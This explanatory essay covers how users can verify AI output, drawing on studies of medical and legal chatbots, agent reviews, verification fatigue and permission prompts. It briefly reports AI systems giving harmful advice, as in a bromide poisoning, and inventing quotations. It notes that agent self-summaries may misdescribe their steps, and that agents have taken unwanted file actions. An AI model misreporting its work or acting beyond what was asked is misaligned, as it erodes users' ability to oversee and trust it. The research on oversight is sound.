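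The first is to recompute one row by hand, which takes about two minutes. An employee who worked 45 hours should get 40 × $20 + 5 × $30, or $950. If the formula wrongly applies the higher rate to all 45 hours, the sheet shows $1,350. Only a row with overtime exposes this error, since the faulty formula and a correct one both give $760 for 38 hours. Recomputing a row also can't reveal that the total at the bottom leaves out the last employee.

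Entering a case with a known answer, such as a week that a bookkeeper has already worked out, takes perhaps five minutes. This can expose a misunderstanding that the owner might repeat when calculating by hand, such as paying for unpaid lunch breaks. The test won't catch a formula that has $20 typed into it instead of using the wage cell, because that formula matches every old payslip and goes wrong only after the first raise.

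The quickest test is to enter an extreme value. If the owner types 1,000 hours into the last row, the total should rise by roughly $29,000. If it doesn't change, the total leaves out that row. But small errors are hard to notice in such a large number. If overtime wrongly began at 38 hours, the result would differ by only $20.

Together, the tests catch most of the errors that any one of them would miss. For example, recomputing the 45-hour row would expose the wrong overtime threshold. All three would miss the fixed wage, but the owner could find it by briefly changing the wage to $25 and seeing whether the pay changes. Unlike a machine-checked proof, a trial covers only the cases the user tries.

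Programs that alter files need to be tested on copies. Someone who wants to rename holiday photos by date and time can run the program on a copied folder of ten pictures and count the files before and after. But if those ten were taken minutes apart, the test won't reveal that the program gives two pictures from the same second the same name and overwrites one. Including a few pictures taken in quick succession can expose this error.

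Trying out an answer is a sensible way to check it only when failure would do little harm, appear quickly and be easy to recognize. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His physicians treated him for days before learning that he had consulted ChatGPT, and they never recovered the conversation.

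### When people use a chatbot for medical advice

A chatbot that scores well on medical questions may not help a lay user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as being a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

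Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The table shows how often at least one of those conditions came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation between the model and a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

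The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. Chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The drop between the first two rows comes partly from what users told the chatbot. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be.

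The second drop happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

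These participants were acting out a script, and the models date from 2024. A real patient knows how the pain feels, but may be frightened. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but users would still have to choose among the suggestions. Research since then has mostly tested models without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health chatbot, launched in January 2026, recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a rate of about 6% for psychiatric emergencies. The cases and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither figure shows what a patient would do with the advice.

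Testing models on simulated patients doesn't replace testing them with people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios didn't predict how people had done. The September 2026 review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 14 studies of chatbots that help patients communicate with doctors, 11 of which evaluated only the chatbots' output.

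### Missing facts and false assumptions

People also leave out important facts when they ask about the law, because users without training don't know which facts an expert would need. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight students without legal training read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. Their messages were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered to the dispute and the others 68.1%. The experiment was small, but the result fits what happened in the medical study.

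Users may also state something false, and the chatbot may base its answer on it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) uses a question from someone whose father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o explained what that section supposedly prohibited. A lawyer answering the same question presumed the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained the offense under that act.

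Newer models often notice a false assumption but may bury the correction. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten replies in which GPT-5 corrected a patient's mistaken belief. In three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, a model may warn against a dangerous diet and then explain how to monitor its progress. Users should therefore look for any sentence that questions the plan itself before reading how to carry it out.

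*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are both the most likely to write questions that mislead a model and the least able to notice when this happens. Users can partly address the problem in a few minutes by writing "Ask me whatever you need to know before you answer" and describing what happened without naming a diagnosis or a law. This can supply the missing facts, but it doesn't help users judge the reply.

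### Telling good advice from bad

Early evidence on whether lay readers can judge medical answers was discouraging. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people answers from doctors and from an older language model. Physicians had marked some of the AI answers as less accurate, but participants rated those answers about as highly as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow them.

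Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a better result. They asked 115 people to judge 15 short replies about complaints such as heartburn and chest pain. Five of the replies contained wrong advice. On average, 58% of participants called the wrong advice inaccurate, and 14% called the right advice inaccurate. If 10% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, about two thirds of the answers such readers rejected would be right.

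The 58% would probably be lower at home, where nobody asks the reader whether the advice is accurate. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which replies were wrong themselves, without a clinician's review. Only 42% objected to the wrong advice about chest pain, where detection mattered most. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less.

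Schneiders and colleagues measured how willing people were to act on legal advice, not whether the advice was accurate. On a nine-point scale, people who didn't know who had written the advice rated their willingness to act at an average of 7.2 for GPT-4o's answers and 6.7 for lawyers' answers. When people knew the source, the difference nearly disappeared.

One pair of answers shows how this preference could do harm. A council had refused permission for a metal fence, and GPT-4o advised the owner to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or color, unless the property is listed or lies in a protected area. Someone who saw only GPT-4o's answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

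Asking for arguments on both sides can help. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts and chose the law that each one broke. Some saw one law suggested by an AI, with a reason, while others saw arguments for and against several laws.

| What people saw | Right choice when the AI was right | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
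|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 87% | 46% | 3 min 24 s |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82% | 74% | 3 min 56 s |

At these rates, the arguments would lead to more right choices overall whenever the AI was right less than about 86% of the time. Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they pointed to a law closely related to the correct one, and the least when they were obviously irrelevant. Participants also chose from a fixed list of laws, which someone with a legal problem at home doesn't have.

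### What an expert's check costs

In *JudgmentLens* (2026), 26 of 34 people without legal training who had been through a court case or similar proceedings said they consulted lawyers or knowledgeable acquaintances to understand a judgment. Whether to consult someone about an AI answer as well depends largely on the price.

The table uses the earlier decision rule and ignores false alarms. It assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, an expert catches 80% of the errors, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. The lawyer's fee is also an assumption, since fees vary widely.

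| Expert | Fee | User's time | Total cost | Worthwhile if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, by phone | None | 10 minutes | $3.33 | $42 |
| Free helpline, with a wait | None | 30 minutes | $10 | $125 |
| Half-hour appointment with a lawyer | $150 | 1 hour | $170 | $2,125 |

Calling a pharmacist is nearly always worthwhile, as in the earlier example of the child's medicine dose. A lawyer's appointment is harder to justify for a dispute over a $900 deposit, and whether it is worth paying for depends heavily on the chatbot's error rate. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, part of which had recently changed. ChatGPT gave confident wrong answers in 6.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. At ChatGPT's rate, the appointment would be worth paying for if an error would cost more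 than about $3,200. At Meta AI's rate, the threshold would be about $670.

Free options are worth trying first. Britain's NHS 111 line and American poison centers take calls at any hour, and many charities give free advice on housing or debt. The delay may matter more than the fee if a legal deadline is close or symptoms are getting worse.

A reassuring answer usually needs an expert's check more than an alarming one, because a person who wrongly stays at home may miss the chance of early treatment, whereas an unnecessary hospital visit takes up an evening. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a person who was wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with the chatbot's answer. A user with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance without taking time to check anything.

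Good preparation helps people get more out of a paid appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an AI system designed to prepare people for a doctor's visit. People who used the specialized versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered a survey right after talking to the AI, so the result doesn't show whether their visits went better.

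It is best to tell the expert the facts before mentioning the AI's answer. The physicians in the Pakistani trial described earlier made worse diagnoses when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors, and an expert who hears a patient's theory first might be misled in the same way. Some experts will consult an AI themselves. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects named in its title in a study of 46 physicians. The user can ask what the expert's opinion is based on besides the chatbot.

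Expert advice is itself a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after paying the bill, because they may have bought something they didn't need. A user can reduce this risk by asking someone whose pay doesn't depend on the answer, such as a financial adviser who charges a fixed fee instead of a commission. Doctors and lawyers can also lose their licenses or face malpractice claims, which gives the user some protection that a chatbot's answer lacks.

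### Reviewing an agent's finished work

An AI agent can open pages, run programs and edit files during a long task, then hand over only the result. The user may be able to check some qualities of that result by looking and others by using it, but need an expert for the rest. Suppose an agent builds a booking website for a guesthouse. The owner can see at once whether the prices and photographs are right, and can test the calendar by trying to book the same room twice for the same night. But the owner needs a security specialist to find out whether a stranger could read the guests' personal details.

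Omissions are harder to find than mistakes. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through 400 emails and list every paid subscription, and the agent returns 14. Checking those 14 against the emails takes about seven minutes at half a minute each, and all of them may be correct. But checking them won't reveal a fifteenth subscription that the agent missed. Reading all 400 emails could reveal it, but that would take 100 minutes at 15 seconds each, and the user turned to the agent to avoid that work.

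The user could first check whether the agent found two or three subscriptions they remember. This takes a minute and exposes a very poor search, but it doesn't test for the forgotten subscriptions, which are the ones that matter. A better check is to read 40 emails chosen at random, which takes ten minutes. If the agent overlooked ten relevant emails, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 10% chance if the agent overlooked a single email.

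A record of the agent's steps can expose some omissions much faster. If it shows that the agent opened 250 emails, the user knows immediately that 150 are missing. If it shows that the agent searched for "subscription" and "renewal", the user may realize that the search missed the gym fee, which the gym calls a "membership".

The record should come from the software that carried out the steps. A summary the model writes afterwards is generated text, like the list itself, and may omit or misdescribe what happened. Even an accurate record can show that the agent opened an email, but not whether it interpreted the contents correctly.

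A record can also reveal actions that the finished list doesn't show, such as canceling a subscription that the user wanted to keep. Few users will read hundreds of lines, but most can search for steps that sent, deleted, bought or changed something. A task that only required reading should have no such steps. An agent that asks permission before each one can prevent unwanted actions, as long as the user still reads the requests.

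## Keeping up the habit of checking

Someone who asks an AI 20 questions a day and takes two minutes to check each answer spends 40 minutes a day on checks, or more than 240 hours a year. Most of these checks find no errors, because most of the answers are right. As AI improves, users have to do more checks for each error they find.

### The cost of finding one error

With an error chance of *p* and a detection rate of *d*, as before, a user finds one error every 1/(*pd*) checks on average. We assume in the table that a check takes two minutes and detects 70% of wrong answers.

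| Chance the answer is wrong | Checks per error found | Time per error found | Chance that 50 checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 16 | Half an hour | 4% |
| 3% | 48 | 1 hour 35 minutes | 35% |
| 1% | 143 | Nearly 5 hours | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1,429 | 48 hours | 97% |

A user who makes five checks a day would find an error about every three days if the AI is wrong 9% of the time, but only about once a month if it is wrong 1% of the time. As errors become rarer, false alarms also make up a larger share of the problems that checks flag (as explained earlier), so checking can seem to cause more trouble than it prevents.

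Under the decision rule, it makes sense to check less as AI improves. But the habit of not checking unimportant answers may carry over to important ones. Someone who has looked up 50 restaurant recommendations without finding a mistake may stop looking up medicine doses too. People may also use a better AI more often. If its error rate falls from 9% to 1% but someone asks it nine times as many questions, they get as many wrong answers as before.

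Psychologists have identified three reasons besides boredom why people miss problems they are supposed to catch: their attention fades during long sessions, they overlook things that rarely occur, and they stop reading messages they have seen many times.

### Attention that fades during a session

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that detection gets worse as signals become rarer and people monitor for longer.

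*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who planned tasks with an AI. Early in the session, participants often recalculated numbers by hand or inspected intermediate results. In the second half, they hurried to finish, checked less and accepted results that looked plausible, although they had described themselves as habitual checkers. Their trust in the AI rose over the same period, so tiredness may not be the only cause.

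Another experiment found the opposite trend. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault but passed the automatic tests. Participants found and fixed 28% of these faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two halves, they saw how their first solutions had done. This feedback, or simply practice, may have outweighed any tiredness.

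Fading attention probably matters little to someone who asks only one question, but it matters more in long sessions, such as reviewing a 20-page AI-written report.

### Errors that people miss because they are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets participants missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one picture in ten contains one.

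One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the effect to drifting attention instead, which would link it to the vigilance decrement.

Asking more people to look doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students labeled pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or harmless. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because most of them made the same mistake.

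None of these experiments used AI answers, and the comparison is imperfect. A baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, while an error in an AI answer could be a wrong date, an invented source or a missing caveat. But a user comparing one claim with one cited page has a more clearly defined task than someone scanning a crowded picture. If rarity does affect this kind of checking, the table above underestimates the checking needed, because it assumes a 70% detection rate however rare errors are. At a 40% detection rate, finding one error when 1% of answers are wrong would take 250 checks, or more than eight hours.

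### Warnings and requests that people stop reading

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps recurring. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes the early studies of how people respond to requests on a screen. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted consent requests with little thought when the requests looked like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people noticed or understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. But people don't ignore every message. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

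Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, which has made this problem more pressing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review such requests. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work with its programming agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

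This fits habituation, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been less careful to begin with. They had none of their own files at stake, so they may have cared less than they would at home. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated reviewer. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

#### How often users approve

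Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so this figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may read plans more closely because plans are less frequent and easier to understand, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

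A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users who had already run 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to *The human in the loop illusion* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

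Anthropic described this rise as a "steady accumulation of trust". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or tiredness instead of trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do, so reading it carefully might not have helped.

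#### What this says about chatbot users

Most of these people were programmers or paid testers. Their behavior and older research on radar, baggage and consent forms suggest that lay users who ask a chatbot everyday questions also develop verification fatigue, but none of these studies followed lay users for weeks and counted how often they checked an answer. This inference is most convincing for general warnings, whose wording never changes. It is less convincing for checks that users choose to make, since no message prompts them.

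### A month of judging news with an AI

A four-week study from the MIT Media Lab comes closer to everyday use, although it measured how well people judged news rather than how often they checked it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people in the United States and Britain to decide whether headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

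Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But participants' accuracy on the new items they judged immediately afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at recognizing fake items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says that participants who relied on AI got worse at detecting misinformation on their own, but the evidence for a lasting loss is weaker than that suggests. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. If they had lost the skill, these scores should have clearly fallen too. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness caused at least part of the larger drop seen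 after chatbot use, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, which would have shown how much of the decline had to do with the chatbot. Some of it could come from boredom, because each session lasted about 40 minutes and people had seen the routine before.

The participants also had little reason to doubt this chatbot, because the researchers had already removed the items it misjudged. When people's first judgment was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. That was sensible with such an accurate chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would do with one that is sometimes wrong.

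Participants judged their own progress poorly. Eighteen of the 67 were skeptical at first but gained confidence in the chatbot over the month, and some said it had taught them to recognize false information. A user who checks news mainly by asking an AI could occasionally judge a few items without it and then look up the answers, which would show whether their judgment is getting worse.

### Checking during working hours

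Few reliable figures exist on how much working time people spend checking and correcting AI output. Cawley (2026) is titled *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*. Taken literally, that would mean more than 20 hours of corrections in a 40-hour week, which is hard to believe as an average across all jobs. Any such figure depends on what people count as "correcting", and a company that sells a remedy benefits from a high number.

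Studies of particular tasks give a better idea of how long checking takes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They were usually confident either way, and in 79% of the missed cases they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A worker who stops checking on feeling confident will therefore often stop too early.

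Checking can also use up all the time that AI saves. If a draft saves 30 minutes of writing but contains 15 claims that take two minutes each to check, no time is saved. One participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* stopped using AI to find research manuscripts because sorting through the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones.

Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated reviewer complete about 25% more code changes. The figure comes from the vendor, and these users chose to switch, so they may have been more productive anyway. Still, it suggests that answering permission requests takes a noticeable part of a programmer's day.

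### Forced pauses

A program can make people wait before they accept an answer or approve a request. In visual search, delays haven't solved the problem that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of failed remedies, including a delay before people could respond. Even an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at didn't make their searches more thorough.

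The programmers who caught hidden faults took longer, but nobody forced them to. They spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when programmers missed the fault, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A compulsory pause gives people time to read and think but doesn't ensure that they do. Ten-second pauses before 100 requests also add up to about 17 minutes. A pause makes more sense before a rare and serious step, such as sending money, than before every command.

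### Planted errors with feedback

Another remedy is to make errors seem more common by planting some and telling people afterwards whether they caught them. Many countries require a version of this at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. The students had to search about a third more pictures. But in a separate experiment, the researchers found no benefit for a kind of target they never planted.

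Epping and colleagues found a less favorable trade-off with 290 people who labeled blood cells on a commercial platform. A third of the pictures had known answers, and participants learned whether they had judged those correctly. When 20% of these pictures showed cancerous cells, the same share as in the other pictures, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the harmless ones. When the researchers raised the share in the known-answer pictures to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having a second person check each scan.

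Planting errors in chatbot answers would be difficult. Users would know where they had put their own errors, so the service would have to plant them and reveal each one before anyone acted on it. If it planted only wrong dates, people would probably get better at finding wrong dates but not at noticing missing caveats. Feedback by itself may still be useful, since payment and feedback together doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

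The extra care users take after seeing a mistake may also wear off quickly. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When one task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden fault, they caught only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Fixed rules

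A user can decide in advance which types of answer always to check. For example, someone might always phone a pharmacist about a dose, always confirm a legal deadline on an official page, and never check a fact that only settles an argument among friends. If one answer a week needs a ten-minute check, checking takes less than nine hours a year, compared with more than 240 for checking everything. Having a rule also keeps the decision from depending on how tired or confident the user feels at the time.

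A rule about what to leave unchecked may not fit a new situation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner that found this problem with permissions people give agents in advance. People also tend to write rules that are too broad. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. "Don't check the opening hours of nearby shops" is safer than "don't check everyday facts", which could also cover the time of the last ferry home.

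Users can leave some of the checking to software. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps for several types of subscription. Users have fewer requests to read as a result, but the automated reviewer checks for risky actions, not false statements. It also misses some dangerous commands, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

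### Checking a random sample

Fixed rules leave most answers unchecked, so the user can't learn from them how often the AI is wrong. Checking a small random sample can give a rough idea. Someone who asks 20 questions a day could check every tenth answer, which would take four minutes a day and amount to 60 checks a month. If the checks catch 70% of errors, the user would find about four a month when the AI is wrong 9% of the time, but usually none when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the 9% rate, the chance of finding no errors in a month is about 2%.

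The user has to choose which answers to check before reading them, because a sample of answers that looked strange would give a misleading error rate. Tools such as *U-Lens* (2026), which rank an answer's claims for checking, are meant to find errors in a particular answer, not to estimate how common errors are.

Checking a sample catches few individual errors. At the 9% rate, a user who asks 600 questions a month gets about 54 wrong answers and finds only four of them by checking the sample. Those four are most useful for improving the fixed rules. If three of them concern train times, for example, the user can start checking every train time before leaving home.

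## Showing evidence and uncertainty beside the answer

So far, the user has had to decide what to check and then find the evidence. A chatbot's designers can do some of that work by showing evidence or uncertainty next to the answer. They commonly do this in four ways.

| Addition | What it could save the user | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | Searching for a page | Find the passage, compare it with the claim, judge the source |
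| Quoted excerpts beside each claim | Opening the page and finding the passage | Compare the excerpt with the claim, judge the source |
| Highlighting of doubtful passages | Deciding which claims to check | Check them |
| A confidence label or percentage | Deciding whether to check the answer at all | Check it if the confidence is low |

Showing evidence or uncertainty beside an answer could make the answer easier to check, or could only make it look as if someone had already checked it. To tell which, researchers have to measure how many correct decisions people make and how long they take. Many studies measure only how much people trust an answer or how often they click. But more trust is good only if the answer is right, and clicking takes time even when it doesn't expose an error.

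Time per correct decision is the average time people spend on an answer divided by the share of answers they judge correctly. Someone who takes one minute per answer and judges half of them correctly spends an average of two minutes per correct decision.

### Source links

Links raise trust even when they are broken or invented. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on topics including gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. People who saw references with the text trusted it more and were more willing to share it, and valid references had no more effect than invalid ones. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results. The experiment did not measure whether people made correct decisions.

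The main danger is that people who never open the links will trust wrong answers because the links are there. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured decisions as well as clicks and time. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was right half the time. The answers included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

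| What came with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 58 seconds |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 64 seconds |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 79 seconds |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 82 seconds |

Links helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while explanations made them accept more answers of both kinds. But people took longer with links and still followed most of the wrong answers. They were also more confident in their final answers when they had links, even if the AI was wrong.

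Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people opened one, they were right 60.1% of the time and took 2.11 minutes. When they had links but didn't open any, they were right 49.2% of the time and took 1.08 minutes. Opening links was therefore associated with better decisions, but also with more time per correct decision (3.5 minutes instead of 2.2).

Unopened links did no visible harm in this experiment. When the AI was wrong, people who ignored the links were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people shown answers without links. The comparison is rough because people chose whether to click, and some participants treated missing links as a warning sign. The links were also all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Li and Aral's result suggests that people would have trusted invented links just as much, but neither experiment tested whether invented links lead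 people to accept more wrong answers.

A respected source may also discourage people from checking. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) varied several features of AI search results at once. People were less likely to verify the information when its sources were highly credible, and cues encouraging them to verify it did not make them more likely to. This is a problem because the audit of Google's Overviews found that a source's quality is a poor guide to whether it supports the claim.

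### Quoted excerpts

In March 2025 Warren and colleagues showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 several chatbot mock-ups and asked what would help them judge the answers. Participants liked excerpts because they could see "exactly which part was taken from the source". They also tended to prefer sources in a dropdown under the answer over sources in a separate pop-up window.

An excerpt could save the user from searching a long report, but a model can invent one, and even a real excerpt leaves out the surrounding text. In the earlier Oscars example, an excerpt with the end time might not show which year's ceremony it refers to.

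Software can catch many invented quotations by searching the source document for the quoted words. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 professionals developing stories about climate change. One version of the tool underlined quotations in green if they matched the source, yellow if they matched partially and red if the match was weak. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the right place. The other version had the same kind of quotations and numbered citations, but no underlines.

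The software underlined 84 of the AI's 1,340 quotations in yellow or red. The researchers checked those 84 by hand and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 the AI had made up and 36 it had attributed to the wrong source. At half a minute each, checking the 84 would take 42 minutes, compared with about 11 hours for all 1,340. But a green underline means only that the quoted words are in the document, and they may not support the AI's claim.

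The underlines attracted attention, but it is less clear that they led to more checking. Participants trusted the tool more with the underlines and hovered over citations or quotations an average of 21.4 times, compared with 3.5 in the plain version. Nearly all of those 21.4 hovers were on the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers on the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell from a total of about 90 to 30. Participants opened slightly more source documents with the underlines, but the difference could be due to chance, and they didn't find checking significantly easier. The study measured trust, clicks and time spent viewing sources, but not whether the stories contained fewer errors.

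Of the studies that measured both time and correct decisions, Si and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, comes closest to testing excerpts. Participants took much longer to read Wikipedia passages than to read ChatGPT's explanation, but they had ten passages to read for each claim. A well-chosen excerpt would save much of that work.

### Highlighting

People generally say that highlighting helps them. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted a design that colored every phrase according to a score for how factual it was, and they rated it easier to check than plain text. These ratings don't show whether participants caught more errors or worked faster.

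An earlier experiment, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), produced more informative ratings. After seeing the highlighted versions, people who had missed the errors in a plain answer rightly trusted the model less, while those who had already noticed the errors trusted it more, perhaps because they saw that the system could identify its own mistakes.

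Li and Aral got a less encouraging result. They marked text in orange where the AI was uncertain and, for some participants, also marked text in green where it was confident. Both versions lowered trust compared with plain text, although orange alone lowered it more. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results, although a prompt to check should increase both. They may have treated the colors as a judgment of the answer rather than a guide to what to look up.

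If highlighting lowers trust in everything, people will also reject correct answers. Li and Aral didn't measure this, but Bo, Wan and Anderson did in an experiment cited by Warren and colleagues. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answers reduced overreliance, but it also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Highlights are therefore better used to choose which claims to check first than to decide which to reject.

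*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found, in an experiment with 148 people, that hiding doubtful content or making it vaguer produced more trust than highlighting it. A company that wants users to trust its chatbot therefore has a reason not to highlight doubtful content. But users can't check a claim they never see, and a vague claim is harder to check than a specific one.

#### Highlighting the facts an answer uses

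Highlighting can also show where an answer's facts come from. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI models mark the important facts in a question and then mark the same facts in the answer. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

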